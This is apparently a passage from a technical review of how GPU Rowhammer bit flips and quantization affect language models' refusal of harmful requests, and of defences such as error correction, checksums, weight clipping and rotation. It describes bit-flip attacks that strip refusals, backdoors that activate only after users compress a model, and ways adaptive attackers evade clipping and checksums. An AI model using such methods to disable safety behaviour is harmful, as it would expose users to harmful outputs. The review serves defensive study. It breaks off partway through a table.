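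In the integer formats, a flip can't make a weight noticeably larger than the largest one already in its group. The high success rates after 150 flips therefore suggest that a model can lose its refusals without any weight becoming more extreme than the ones it already had. Creating an enormous weight may just let the attacker succeed with fewer flips.

This conclusion is tentative because Zahran and colleagues did not report perplexity or accuracy on ordinary tasks, and some of the models may have degraded badly by the time they stopped refusing. The results also varied widely by judge. For the unmodified 8-bit floating-point version of Llama-3-8B, two judges marked 3.8% and 3.1% of the answers as harmful, while a third marked 59.7%. In the 16-bit models, using a different set of 32 example requests to choose the flips changed the highest success rate by up to 20.1 points.

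In the 16-bit and 4-bit models, most of the changes were in attention blocks, often in value-projection matrices. In the 8-bit models, more were in MLP blocks, particularly in the final matrix of each block. Super weights occur in this kind of matrix, but each matrix also has tens of millions of other weights. Zahran and colleagues did not compare the weights they changed with existing outliers either.

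When the attacked 16-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini were converted to either 8-bit format, the attack success rates stayed almost the same. Conversion to 4 bits reduced the rate from 84.9% to 39.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 86.8% to 62.3% for Phi-4-mini. Someone who unknowingly downloads a tampered 16-bit model and compresses it to 8 bits would therefore probably not remove the tampering.

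### Attacks with a single flip

Some studies report large effects from one flipped bit, but they mostly show that a model can fail, not that its refusals can be removed. *GPUHammer*, for example, reports that a flipped bit made image models useless, and these models had no refusal behaviour.

In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) flipped single bits in compressed versions of Qwen and DeepSeek models. They reported that when they flipped bits selected to cause harmful output, 91.2% of samples got past the model's safety barriers. In one case, a model answered a user's ordinary question by saying that humans should be exterminated.

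However, the average accuracy of these models was only 0.052, compared with 0.573 for models with randomly chosen flips, and the paper describes the result as a comprehensive collapse. A broken model can produce an alarming sentence without being able to help with a harmful request. In a demonstration on real hardware, Yan and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero, which is also a general failure rather than a loss of refusal. This study therefore does not show that one flip can remove refusal from a working language model.

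### How exposed real hardware is

*GPUHammer* reported the first bit flips on a discrete graphics card. Lin and colleagues produced eight flips in four sections of an A6000's GDDR6 memory. They found none on a laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. They ran the experiments with error correction switched off.

NVIDIA confirmed the problem and advised customers to switch on error correction. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company said that error correction had stopped the attack in the researchers' tests. The advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. But customers do not always follow such advice, or cannot. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and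 colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out GPUs with GDDR6 memory and left error correction off by default.

The *GPUBreach* attack also showed that bit flips can do more than alter a model's weights. A program with ordinary permissions used them to gain access to all of the GPU's memory, including a language model's weights, and then took control of the whole computer. An attacker with that much control could change any weight directly without finding a few sensitive bits, so it would matter little whether the model had outliers.

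Later in 2026, in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction off, compared with 16 in the original *GPUHammer* tests. These rates are close to the highest reported for ordinary CPU memory. An attacker with this many flips might no longer be limited to two useful bits, as Coalson and colleagues were, but nobody appears to have repeated their attack with the new method.

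The *GPUThor* study was also the first to defeat error correction on a GPU. In four sections of an A6000's memory, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the system detected but could not repair and one that it did not detect. The detected errors stopped every program on the card until a reset, so they would normally cause an outage rather than make a model answer harmful requests. However, the researchers found ways to use both kinds of error to take control of the computer.

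The *GPUThor* study did not try to remove refusal, which would be much harder to do directly with error correction on. Coalson and colleagues needed at least 19 changes to chosen weights to remove refusal on the same type of GPU, but the *GPUThor* study found only one silent error in about as much memory as the first *GPUHammer* tests covered. Taking control of the computer first would be more practical.

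NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, notes in a security bulletin that the attack had no entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It describes Rowhammer as a general problem with memory chips, not one specific to NVIDIA.

It is less clear how vulnerable data-centre GPUs are. Many of them, including the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues state that nobody had yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with this memory. The *GPUThor* tests later found no flips on an A30, another data-centre GPU with HBM, or on several newer cards with other kinds of memory. The tests did not include the A100 or H100.

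HBM may still be vulnerable despite these negative results. The *GPUHammer* paper cites laboratory tests that flipped bits in an older generation of HBM using special equipment, and the failed attacks on complete GPUs may have used the wrong access patterns. Some newer memory also corrects errors inside the chip, which can hide flips from researchers. So far, the demonstrated attack on refusal applies to open models on a shared workstation GPU without error correction, and no published test has shown it working on the memory in the main data-centre GPUs.

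## Quantization, outliers and refusal

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies of the models that developers tested. They are usually compressed by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. This changes nearly every weight a little, by an amount that depends on the largest weights nearby. Outliers can therefore affect refusal in an ordinary downloaded model, even without a fault or an attacker. 4-bit compression sometimes weakens refusal while barely changing general ability. The effect varies between models and even between compressed copies of the same model, and outliers explain only part of it.

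### How one large weight erases its neighbours

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. A block of weights shares one step size, and the computer stores each weight as a whole number of steps. Four bits can represent sixteen different numbers, and a common version uses those from −7 to 7:

step = largest magnitude in the block ÷ 7

stored number = weight ÷ step, rounded to the nearest whole number

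To use a weight, the model multiplies the stored number by the step. The table shows what happens to four small weights in a block of their own, and in a block that also contains a weight of 3.0:

| Original weight | Without the outlier (step 0.017) | With the outlier (step 0.43) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 steps = 0.103 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −3 steps = −0.051 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 4 steps = 0.069 | 0 |
| −0.12 | −7 steps = −0.120 | 0 |
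| 3.0 | – | 7 steps = 3.0 |

The outlier stays unchanged, but the four small weights are rounded to zero. Real weights are rarely as large as 3.0. With an outlier of 0.83, like the largest weight in OLMo-1B, three of the four small weights would become 0.12 or −0.12 and the fourth would become zero. Another version of the method measures from the smallest weight in the block instead of from zero. With the 3.0 outlier, it would round the four small weights to two values, about −0.12 and 0.09.

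Some methods also quantize activations, where the outliers are far more extreme. If all the activations in a layer of LLaMA2-7B shared one 8-bit scale, a massive activation of 2,600 would make the quantization step about 20, and nearly all activations except the massive ones would round to zero.

Quantization can therefore damage refusal even if refusal does not depend on outliers, because the weights or activations that produce refusals can share a scale with an outlier.

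### Ways of handling outliers

One remedy is to keep the outliers at higher precision. *LLM.int8()* does this for the activation coordinates with the largest values. According to Yu and colleagues, this is also the most common approach for weights, but handling hundreds of thousands of them separately slows the hardware down.

Smaller blocks limit how many weights an outlier can affect, but they take more memory because every block has to store its own scale. In the 4-bit format of mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers, blocks of 64 weights take up 4.5 bits per weight in total, and blocks of 32 take up 5.

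It is also possible to move scale between activations and weights, because dividing one and multiplying the other by the same number leaves their product unchanged:

60 × 0.05 = (60 ÷ 10) × (0.05 × 10) = 6 × 0.5 = 3

SmoothQuant shrinks large activations before rounding them. Before rounding the weights, AWQ enlarges those that multiply large activations, which makes their rounding error proportionally smaller.

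Rotation spreads an outlier over many coordinates. For example, a rotation can turn the activations (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value. A matching change to the weights keeps the result the same. With 4,096 coordinates, the same kind of rotation can shrink a single outlier by a factor of 64.

Yu and colleagues propose preserving only the super weights, of which they found at most six in any model. Their method sets these aside, caps the other large weights and restores the super weights afterwards. This lets round-to-nearest quantization work with much larger blocks.

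Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, describes AWQ, GPTQ and the "k-quants" in GGUF files as the three mainstream families of methods for running models locally. GPTQ uses small blocks and chooses the rounded values using sample text. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, and Q4_K_M is one of its 4-bit settings. The three families don't include rotation or preserving only super weights.

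### Refusal before and after ordinary quantization

Kadadekar compared compressed versions of six models with up to 7 billion weights and found that some refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by 61.8 percentage points after AWQ and 68.2 points after GPTQ. The rate fell by 21 to 23 points for Llama-3.2-3B and by 12 to 16 points for Mistral-7B. In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by at least 10 points while a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The GGUF versions preserved refusals much better. Their refusal rates, as scored by a language model, changed by less than 3 points in every model with Q4_K_M and by up to 16 points at 2 bits.

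The quality measure compares a model's answers with reference answers, and for Llama-3.2-1B it rose by more than 8 points after compression. The model is unlikely to have improved by losing three quarters of its bits, so the measure is probably a poor one for ability. The results are strong evidence that a routine quality check can miss lost refusals, but weaker evidence that general ability survived.

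Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models and found that 4-bit AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of them. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Three other studies allow a rough comparison between refusal and general ability:

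- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, compressed two chat models with AWQ and tested them with sampling settings chosen to weaken refusal.
- Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared AWQ with plain 4-bit rounding in two Qwen3 models.
- *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* covers five methods and three models.

The table shows some of their results before and after 4-bit compression:

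| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | Other ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AWQ | 29.8% → 42.4% | Instruction following: 71.4 → 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain rounding | 14.7% → 19.0% | General knowledge: 71.6% → 67.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AWQ | 14.7% → 11.0% | General knowledge: 71.6% → 70.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plain rounding | 56.7% → 77.6% | Coding: 41.5% → 9.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AWQ | 56.7% → 60.2% | Coding: 41.5% → 38.4% |
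| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 9.7% → 11.0% | Multiple-choice safety questions: 76.5% → 34.7% |

Refusal clearly fell faster than general ability only in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The changes in Qwen3-4B are hard to tell from chance, because Agnihotri and colleagues used only 300 requests. The larger change in Qwen3-1.7B occurred mostly because the model stopped producing coherent text. After plain rounding, 42% of its answers to these requests were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, compared with 3% before. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by more than half while refusals hardly changed, which is the opposite of what the safety claim implies.

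Agnihotri and colleagues found that, after plain rounding, Qwen3-4B went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%, although it followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before. Many of these requests were morally ambiguous, so compression may affect close decisions more than refusals of plainly harmful requests.

English-language tests can also miss a drop in refusals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* found changes of less than 3 points on one set of harmful English requests, except for one combination of model and method that failed completely. In Arabic, GPTQ reduced the share of safe answers from 31.9% to 15.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 81.4% to 72.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of this decline may come from nonsensical rather than harmful answers, because the judge put irrelevant answers in their own category instead of counting them as safe.

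### Why studies disagree

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* suggests a reason for the conflicting results. It compared three small chat models with 4-bit copies made with mlx-lm's default rounding, and found that quantization can increase or decrease refusal.

One test supplied the first few words of a compliant answer and measured how often the model continued with harmful content. In Qwen2.5-3B, this rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after compression, as judged by a language model. Human labels showed a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. In another test, the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama-3.2-3B complied with fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after compression. The model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either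 test.

The study then tested whether any weight change of the same size would have had these effects. It made six altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B and of Llama-3.2-3B, either by shuffling the rounding errors among the weights in each block or by replacing them with random noise. The average effect was close to zero in both models. When the study reversed the sign of every rounding error, the estimated effect also changed direction, although the reversed copies did not differ significantly from the originals.

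Shuffling the errors keeps their sizes, which depend on the range of weights in each block. If an outlier harmed refusal only by making the quantization steps larger, the shuffled copies should have behaved like the real compressed model. In Qwen2.5-3B they did not, so it matters which weights receive which errors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled copies showed about half of the real effect on average, so the size of the errors may matter more there.

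Two careful studies of the same model can disagree because programs that produce 4-bit copies can round individual weights differently. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M did not significantly change refusal in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. An 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed the judge's verdict on 9.6% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and left the overall refusal rate about the same. A few changed answers are therefore not evidence that compression has weakened refusal.

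### Whether handling outliers protects refusal

Handling outliers better often protects a model's general ability, but its effect on refusal is inconsistent. In Qwen3-1.7B, 7.6% of answers were incoherent with AWQ, compared with 42% after plain rounding. AWQ also removed the change in refusal that default rounding caused in Llama-3.2-3B, but not the one in Qwen2.5-3B. Using blocks of 32 instead of 64 only reduced that change in Qwen2.5-3B from 6.2 points to 4.1.

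Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared three 4-bit methods that handle outliers in different ways. The table shows the share of safe answers to 1,067 difficult questions:

| Method | Treatment of outliers | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | Moves scale between activations and weights | 89.5% | 83.1% |
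| QUIK | Keeps the most important values at higher precision | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | Rotation, with a different kind of rounding | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which keeps outliers intact, was the safest method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. If outliers were the main threat to refusal, it should have helped both models. Where safety fell most, accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions also fell, by 10.6 points for QuIP# on Llama and 6.5 points for QUIK on Mistral. This looks more like general degradation than a separate loss of refusal. The study did not test plain rounding, so it does not show how much any of the methods improves on it.

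*Preserving Fairness and Safety* reports the clearest failure involving outliers: SmoothQuant made Gemma-7B produce only invalid or irrelevant answers. The paper attributes this to activation spikes. Models with Gemma's type of MLP block are prone to such spikes. Two automatic judges nevertheless scored the broken model at a 100% attack success rate, up from 5.4% and 9.3%. Without a check for coherence, these scores would look like a complete loss of refusal caused by outliers.

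None of these studies measured refusal after compression that preserved only the super weights. Such a test would show whether protecting these few indispensable weights also protects refusal.

### Compressing the cache

More direct evidence about outliers comes from compressing a model's cache of intermediate results, which consists of vectors called keys and values. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, stored the caches of 11 models in fewer bits, left the weights unchanged, and counted how many of each model's original refusals turned into compliance.

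Mistral-7B is the best example of refusal failing before fluency. With a 4-bit cache, it lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, even though its perplexity had risen to 31. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but it had already collapsed at 6 bits, where its perplexity had grown about 1,800-fold. These results do not support a general rule that refusal fails first.

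Xu and colleagues also asked whether refusal depends on the same channels (coordinates of the key and value vectors) as the outliers. If all channels share one scale, the outliers determine the step size. A channel with a small range then loses most of its detail, and giving it a scale of its own should restore it. Under their assumptions, the benefit for a channel is

share of squared rounding error removed = 1 − (range of the channel ÷ range of the largest channel)²

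Giving a channel its own quantization scale removes 99% of its squared error if its range is a tenth of the largest channel's, but it doesn't reduce the error in the outlier channel, whose range already sets the shared scale. If separate scales preserved refusal much better than a shared one, that would therefore suggest that refusal depends mainly on ordinary channels.

In the layer where compression harmed refusal most, separate scales prevented 50% to 100% of the loss of refusals, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues treat a figure below 30% as a sign that refusal depends on the outlier channels, and none of the 11 models fell below that threshold. In these models, outliers seem to harm refusal mostly by making other channels less precise. This fits the weak overlap that Siu and colleagues found between refusal and large values in the residual stream.

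However, the test does not isolate refusal, because separate scales make every ordinary channel more precise, including those that general ability depends on. Gemma-2-9B lost 92.0% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache, and smaller groups of channels reduced this loss to 2.7%, but the model had collapsed at 2 bits and probably regained its fluency too. Mistral-7B had stayed fluent, and smaller groups reduced its loss from 15.2% to 7.3%. This is better evidence that outliers can damage refusal through a shared scale, but it comes from one model.

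*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, argues that a model's post-training, not its architecture, determines how concentrated its refusal is. If so, two models with the same outliers could respond differently to the same compression.

### Models that misbehave only after compression

A publisher can also release a model that seems safe at full precision but misbehaves once users compress it. Dong, Li and Guo (2025), in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, trace this idea to work by Egashira and colleagues in 2024. Testing only the published file would not reveal the problem.

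Egashira and colleagues also studied over-refusal, in which the compressed model turns down legitimate requests. The same group's follow-up on GGUF files, *Mind the Gap* (2025), tested over-refusal along with insecure code and the insertion of chosen content into answers. In its main over-refusal tests, compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B refused between 21.7% and 29.3% of harmless requests. This shows that a publisher can make a compressed model refuse more, but the concern here is a model that refuses less.

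Dong and colleagues tested the loss of refusal directly. Their models kept their safety behaviour at full precision, but jailbreaks succeeded more than 90% of the time after compression. The researchers designed this vulnerability to persist even if users trained the model further on their own data before compressing it.

Earlier attacks of this kind had not worked against the more sophisticated quantization methods. In 2026, *Widening the Gap* reported high success rates against AWQ, GPTQ and another type of GGUF quantization, across three models and three attack scenarios. It describes a wide range of malicious behaviour, so its success rates do not specifically measure lost refusal.

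*Widening the Gap* is the study most closely related to outliers because its attack relies on them. It shows that someone who controls a model file can make use of outliers. But since the model's publisher adds these outliers on purpose, the result is not evidence that the outliers in an ordinary model are a weak point for its refusals.

In all of these attacks, the publisher controls the whole file and can change as many weights as necessary. Dong and colleagues, for example, retrained the model before releasing it. These studies therefore don't show that a tiny edit is enough. A publisher with this much control could release a model that never refuses, but an attack that takes effect only after compression lets the published version pass safety tests.

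### Testing the model that people will use

Testing the compressed model itself is the most important check. Tests on the original cannot reveal that a model was designed to misbehave after compression, and they may also miss changes that compression causes by accident. Kadadekar recommends running safety tests alongside quality tests, not only when quality looks suspicious.

Perplexity and similar measures are not enough to show whether quantization has changed a model's safety behaviour. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise* reports that a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with only half the usual rounding error predicted text about as well as the original, but complied with 5.8 percentage points fewer jailbreak prompts.

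Inspecting a model's internals is not a reliable way to detect lost refusals either. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction stayed almost the same in every compressed model (similarity above 0.97, where 1 is identical), even in models that had lost most of their refusals. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals worked better. It flagged all ten versions in which refusal had fallen sharply while quality held up, and cleared about half of the versions tested. But Kadadekar had tuned the score on the same models, so it would need recalibration elsewhere and cannot replace a safety test.

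*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise* recommends giving the same prompts to the original and compressed models, with an 8-bit copy as a control for chance changes. It also recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, because none of its 8-bit copies showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests. However, Chen and colleagues found that 8-bit AWQ raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 29.8% to 39.1%.

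The test should also use the same settings as the deployed model, including the cache format. Prasad and Pal recommend sampling several answers to each request, because models with weak safety often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on another at more random settings. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals, with no change to its weights, when it used one of the 8-bit cache formats in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

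## Protections and how well they work

A fault can reach a model through its memory, its stored file or its calculations, and most protections cover only one of these. For example, error-correcting memory doesn't detect changes made to the file before it was loaded, and a signature on the file doesn't detect a bit that flips afterwards. Several protections that add little overhead work well against accidents, but fewer work against attackers who know about them. Researchers have tested only a few to see whether they preserve a model's refusal of harmful requests.

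### Protecting the memory

Error-correcting memory normally repairs one flipped bit and detects two. Lin and colleagues report in *GPUThor* that on NVIDIA's workstation cards, these limits probably apply to each 16-byte block of data (eight 16-bit weights), which shares one byte of check bits. If three or more bits flip in a block, the hardware may change the wrong bit and pass on bad data without reporting an error.

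With error correction off, the attack in *GPUThor* caused about 189,000 bit flips in the tested parts of four cards. Error correction would have repaired more than 99.5% of them, because all but about 780 were the only flip in their 16 bytes. The other 780 or so formed 387 pairs, which the hardware would have detected, and two groups of three, which it would have missed.

Error correction is much less effective at keeping a card running during an attack. With it on, an A6000 averaged one unrepairable error per hour, and each forced a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate one every 20 minutes for the more vulnerable A5000. Recovery in a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes, so an attack could keep an A5000 offline about half the time. Data-centre cards from the A100 onwards have the same level of error correction but can confine an error to the program it affects.

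Error correction has a moderate overhead. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues found that on an A6000 it took up 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Systems leave it off by default because cards of this type keep the check bits in ordinary memory.

In its August 2026 guidance, as relayed by OSG, NVIDIA warns that error correction is not a complete solution by itself. It recommends also switching on the hardware unit that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach. Lin and colleagues still took control of a computer with both protections on, but only by using the single silent error they had found. Using the more common detected errors, they took control only when that unit was off.

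The guidance also advises operators to monitor memory errors. A sudden rise in repaired errors is a good warning sign, because nearly every flip leaves a repaired-error record. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it never includes silent errors.

The demonstrated attack on refusal requires the attacker to run programs on the victim's GPU, so the most direct protection is not to share a GPU with untrusted users. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says this is expensive for cloud companies, whose business depends on renting out shared GPUs by the hour. It adds that a GPU with only one customer is still exposed if it runs untrusted code, such as a downloaded package or a program an AI agent has written.

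A complete fix would require new hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error-correcting codes, which would use more memory and bandwidth, or memory chips that count how often programs access each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

### Checking the stored weights

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a group of weights. If the number is different when recalculated later, at least one weight has changed, and reloading a clean copy removes the damage. Regular reloading undoes bit flips like those of Coalson and colleagues even without checksums.

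Checking weights while a model is running can be slow. Liu and Chen adapted RADAR, a checksum method that its developers had tested on image models, to language models running on an NVIDIA H200. The checksums needed only 0.05% more storage and slowed prompt reading by 2–5%, but they more than doubled the time to write each token in the two largest models.

Detecting an error is also not enough if the system can't restore the original weights. When RADAR finds an error in a group of 512 weights, it disables the whole group. In Liu and Chen's random-fault tests, the flip rate was so high that most groups contained at least one error. All four models collapsed in every trial with RADAR, although they had survived most trials without it. This result is weak evidence about how well RADAR handles occasional errors.

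Short checksums are also weak against an attacker who knows how they work. RADAR's have only two bits, so unrelated groups of weights often share a checksum. Liu and Chen took three single flips that each made an unprotected model collapse, and found that two flips could cause the same collapse without changing RADAR's checksums. A cryptographic hash, a much longer checksum that an attacker can't realistically match, avoids this problem. It takes longer to compute, so it is better suited to checking a file when the model loads than to checking weights during every answer.

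Coalson and colleagues point out that methods that check the whole model add a lot of overhead, while those with less overhead monitor only the weights that matter most for general accuracy. Refusal may depend on other weights. *BitFlipScope* (2025) proposes a way to locate and repair corrupted parts of a language model.

A digital signature shows that a file is the one its publisher released, which protects users from copies that someone else has altered. It does not protect them from a publisher who has designed the model to misbehave after compression. A compressed copy also does not match the original signature, so whoever makes the copy has to test it and sign it again.

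A simpler check is to send the running model a few harmful requests from time to time. After the attack by Coalson and colleagues, Llama-2-7B answered 86.8% of such requests. If its answers are independent, it has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of refusing five in a row. This check would miss a small drop in refusals of borderline requests, but it should reliably detect damage this severe, whatever the cause.

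### Limiting the range of weights and activations

Faults often produce unusually large numbers, so several protections simply forbid them. The best known is Ranger, which *RangeGuard* (2026) describes as keeping each layer's activations within the range recorded during normal use. Coalson and colleagues tested Ranger against their attack by limiting the output of every layer. They also tested weight clipping, which returns any weight outside its layer's original range to the nearest limit before each answer. The table shows attack success rates:

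| Model | No defence | Activation limits | Weight clipping | Weight clipping, attacker knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 12.6% | 67.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 1.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 80.5% | 81.1% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| Average | 87.2% | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |

The activation limits made no difference on average, and Coalson and colleagues think massive activations are the likely reason. In LLaMA2-7B, a single limit for the whole layer has to allow values of about 2,600, so an ordinary activation of 0.2 could grow 13,000-fold without exceeding it. In this case, the outliers in a healthy model weaken its safety by making a protection useless, even if the attack never changes them.

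Separate limits for each coordinate could be much tighter than a single shared limit at most coordinates, since massive activations occur at only a few. These limits might still not stop the attack, because it may not need unusually large activations to affect refusal.

Weight clipping almost restored the models' normal refusal rates, which is further evidence that the original attack relied on making weights very large. But when the attacker knew about the clipping, it prevented only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Outliers also loosen the clipping limits. For example, in a layer whose largest weight is 0.83, a weight of 0.005 could grow to 166 times its size and still be within the range.

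Clipping might work better on real hardware than these figures suggest. The 70.2% figure appears to come from simulations in which the attacker could flip any bit. On the A6000 that Coalson and colleagues attacked, the only useful flips were in the highest exponent bit, and those flips would push most weights far outside their layer's range. The hardware attack would be worth repeating with clipping switched on.

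### Catching errors in the computation

The most thorough way to detect an error in a calculation is to do it twice and compare the results. This roughly doubles the work, but in *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues reduced the overhead to 3–14% during training by using calculations that training already repeats and time when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Repetition can't detect a flipped bit in a stored weight, because both calculations use the same wrong weight and give the same result.

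A cheaper method uses a property of matrix multiplication: the sum of the outputs equals the result of adding up each column of the matrix first and then multiplying those totals by the input. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and an input of (5, 6):

outputs: 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39, which add up to 56

column totals: 4 and 6, so 4×5 + 6×6 = 56

If the two sums differ, the calculation contains an error. The check takes little compute because it needs only one extra row of multiplication, however many rows the matrix has.

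Repeating a calculation after every small error wastes energy, since models tolerate many of them. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that repeats a calculation only when the errors are large and numerous enough to matter. The extra circuits add 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use. The researchers ran one part of the small model OPT-1.3B at a low voltage, which saves energy but causes errors. These errors raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by only 0.29 with *ReaLM*.

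*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) protects only the layers where errors do the most harm, restricting their activations to a range as Ranger does. Across seven language models, this method reduced silent data corruption by 92.92% and increased running time by an average of 3.42%. Range limits can work against random faults even if they fail against a deliberate attack, because the most damaging random bit flips create numbers as large as 10³⁸, which exceed even very loose limits.

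*FT2* is easier to adopt because it works in software, while *ReaLM* requires new chips. *ReaLM* also assumes that error-correcting memory already corrects flipped bits in the weights. The published figures for both methods cover general errors or performance, not refusal. They support using the methods for reliability but don't show that either protects safety behaviour.

The *ReaLM* experiments also suggest that an outlier created by a fault can do more harm than an ordinary error. The most sensitive matrices were the last in each attention block and the last in each MLP block. A very large error in either affects all the other coordinates when the model rescales the residual stream, while errors in the other matrices mostly stayed local.

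### Spreading outliers by rotation

Liu and Chen's defence is the only one of these designed around outliers. Like some compression methods, it uses a rotation, but its aim is to stop large activations from magnifying errors in the weights.

A rotation Q changes the coordinates of the activations X, and a matching change to the weights W cancels it out:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. Suppose the activations are (6, 0) and the weights are (0.5, 0.2). The output is 6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 = 3. After a suitable rotation, the activations are about (4.24, 4.24) and the weights are about (0.495, 0.212). The output is still 3, but an error of 0.5 in the first weight now changes it by about 2.1 instead of 3.

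The benefit grows with the number of coordinates, because spreading an activation evenly over n of them divides it by the square root of n:

6 ÷ √768 ≈ 0.22

In a layer with 768 coordinates, the same error of 0.5 would therefore change the output by only about 0.11. Liu and Chen spread the largest activations most widely and save time by mixing the others less. The method needs no retraining and leaves the model's calculations unchanged apart from rounding. It reduces the contribution of each large activation, but contributions from different coordinates can still add up, so some activations may still be large.

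They tested the defence on eight models with between 125 million and 14 billion weights, all stored in 8 bits. In each test, an attacker with access to the protected weights chose up to 100 flips, one at a time, to do as much damage as possible. The table compares the number of flips before perplexity exceeded 100, along with the costs that Liu and Chen measured on four of the models:

| Protection | Flips before collapse | Extra storage | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per token written |
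|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–18 | – | – | – |
| Liu and Chen's rotation | 79 to over 100 | 0.1–0.6% | 5–14% | 0.5–10% |
| QuaRot, a rotation for compression | 40 to over 100 | 0.02–0.1% | 14–68% | 4–15% |
| RADAR checksums | at most 100 | 0.05% | 2–5% | −1% to 131% |
| FaR, which rewires connections | at most 46 | 1.4% | 149–759% | 51–221% |

With Liu and Chen's rotation, six of the eight models survived all 100 flips. Qwen2.5-7B also kept nearly all of its accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The ordinary compression rotation protected the five largest models equally well, so anyone who uses one for compression may already have much of this protection. The overhead figures for RADAR and FaR come from Liu and Chen's own versions of those methods, and the original developers' versions might be faster.

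A further experiment is strong evidence that outliers caused the collapses. Liu and Chen applied the same amount of mixing but chose at random which coordinates to spread most widely. After 100 flips, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B was about 181,000, compared with 5.3 when they spread the largest activations most. The targeted version also did better in all 12 comparisons across four models.

Liu and Chen measured only perplexity and task accuracy, not whether rotation prevents the loss of refusal. There are reasons to doubt that it would. Their attacker tried to make models collapse, while an attack on refusal tries to keep them working. They also tested only 8-bit weights, in which a bit flip can't create an enormous number. Rotation may not offset the much larger errors that flips can cause in 16-bit weights, and it helps little if the flipped weight multiplies an ordinary activation.

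The method also does not protect the weights used in rescaling, the table that turns tokens into vectors, or the scales of the 8-bit format. An error in one of those scales affects a whole group of weights.

### Filtering the output

An output filter can stop harmful answers no matter how the model was damaged. A prompt filter is much less useful here, because a model that no longer refuses harmful requests can answer one that is plainly worded and has none of the strange text that such filters often look for.

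Coalson and colleagues tested two defences that change how the model produces its answer. SafeDecoding uses a second copy of the model, trained to be more cautious, to influence the choice of each token. Intention Analysis asks the model to consider what the user wants before it answers. The table shows attack success rates, including those for attackers who knew about each defence:

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SafeDecoding, known | Intention Analysis | Intention Analysis, known |
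|---|---|---|---|---|---|
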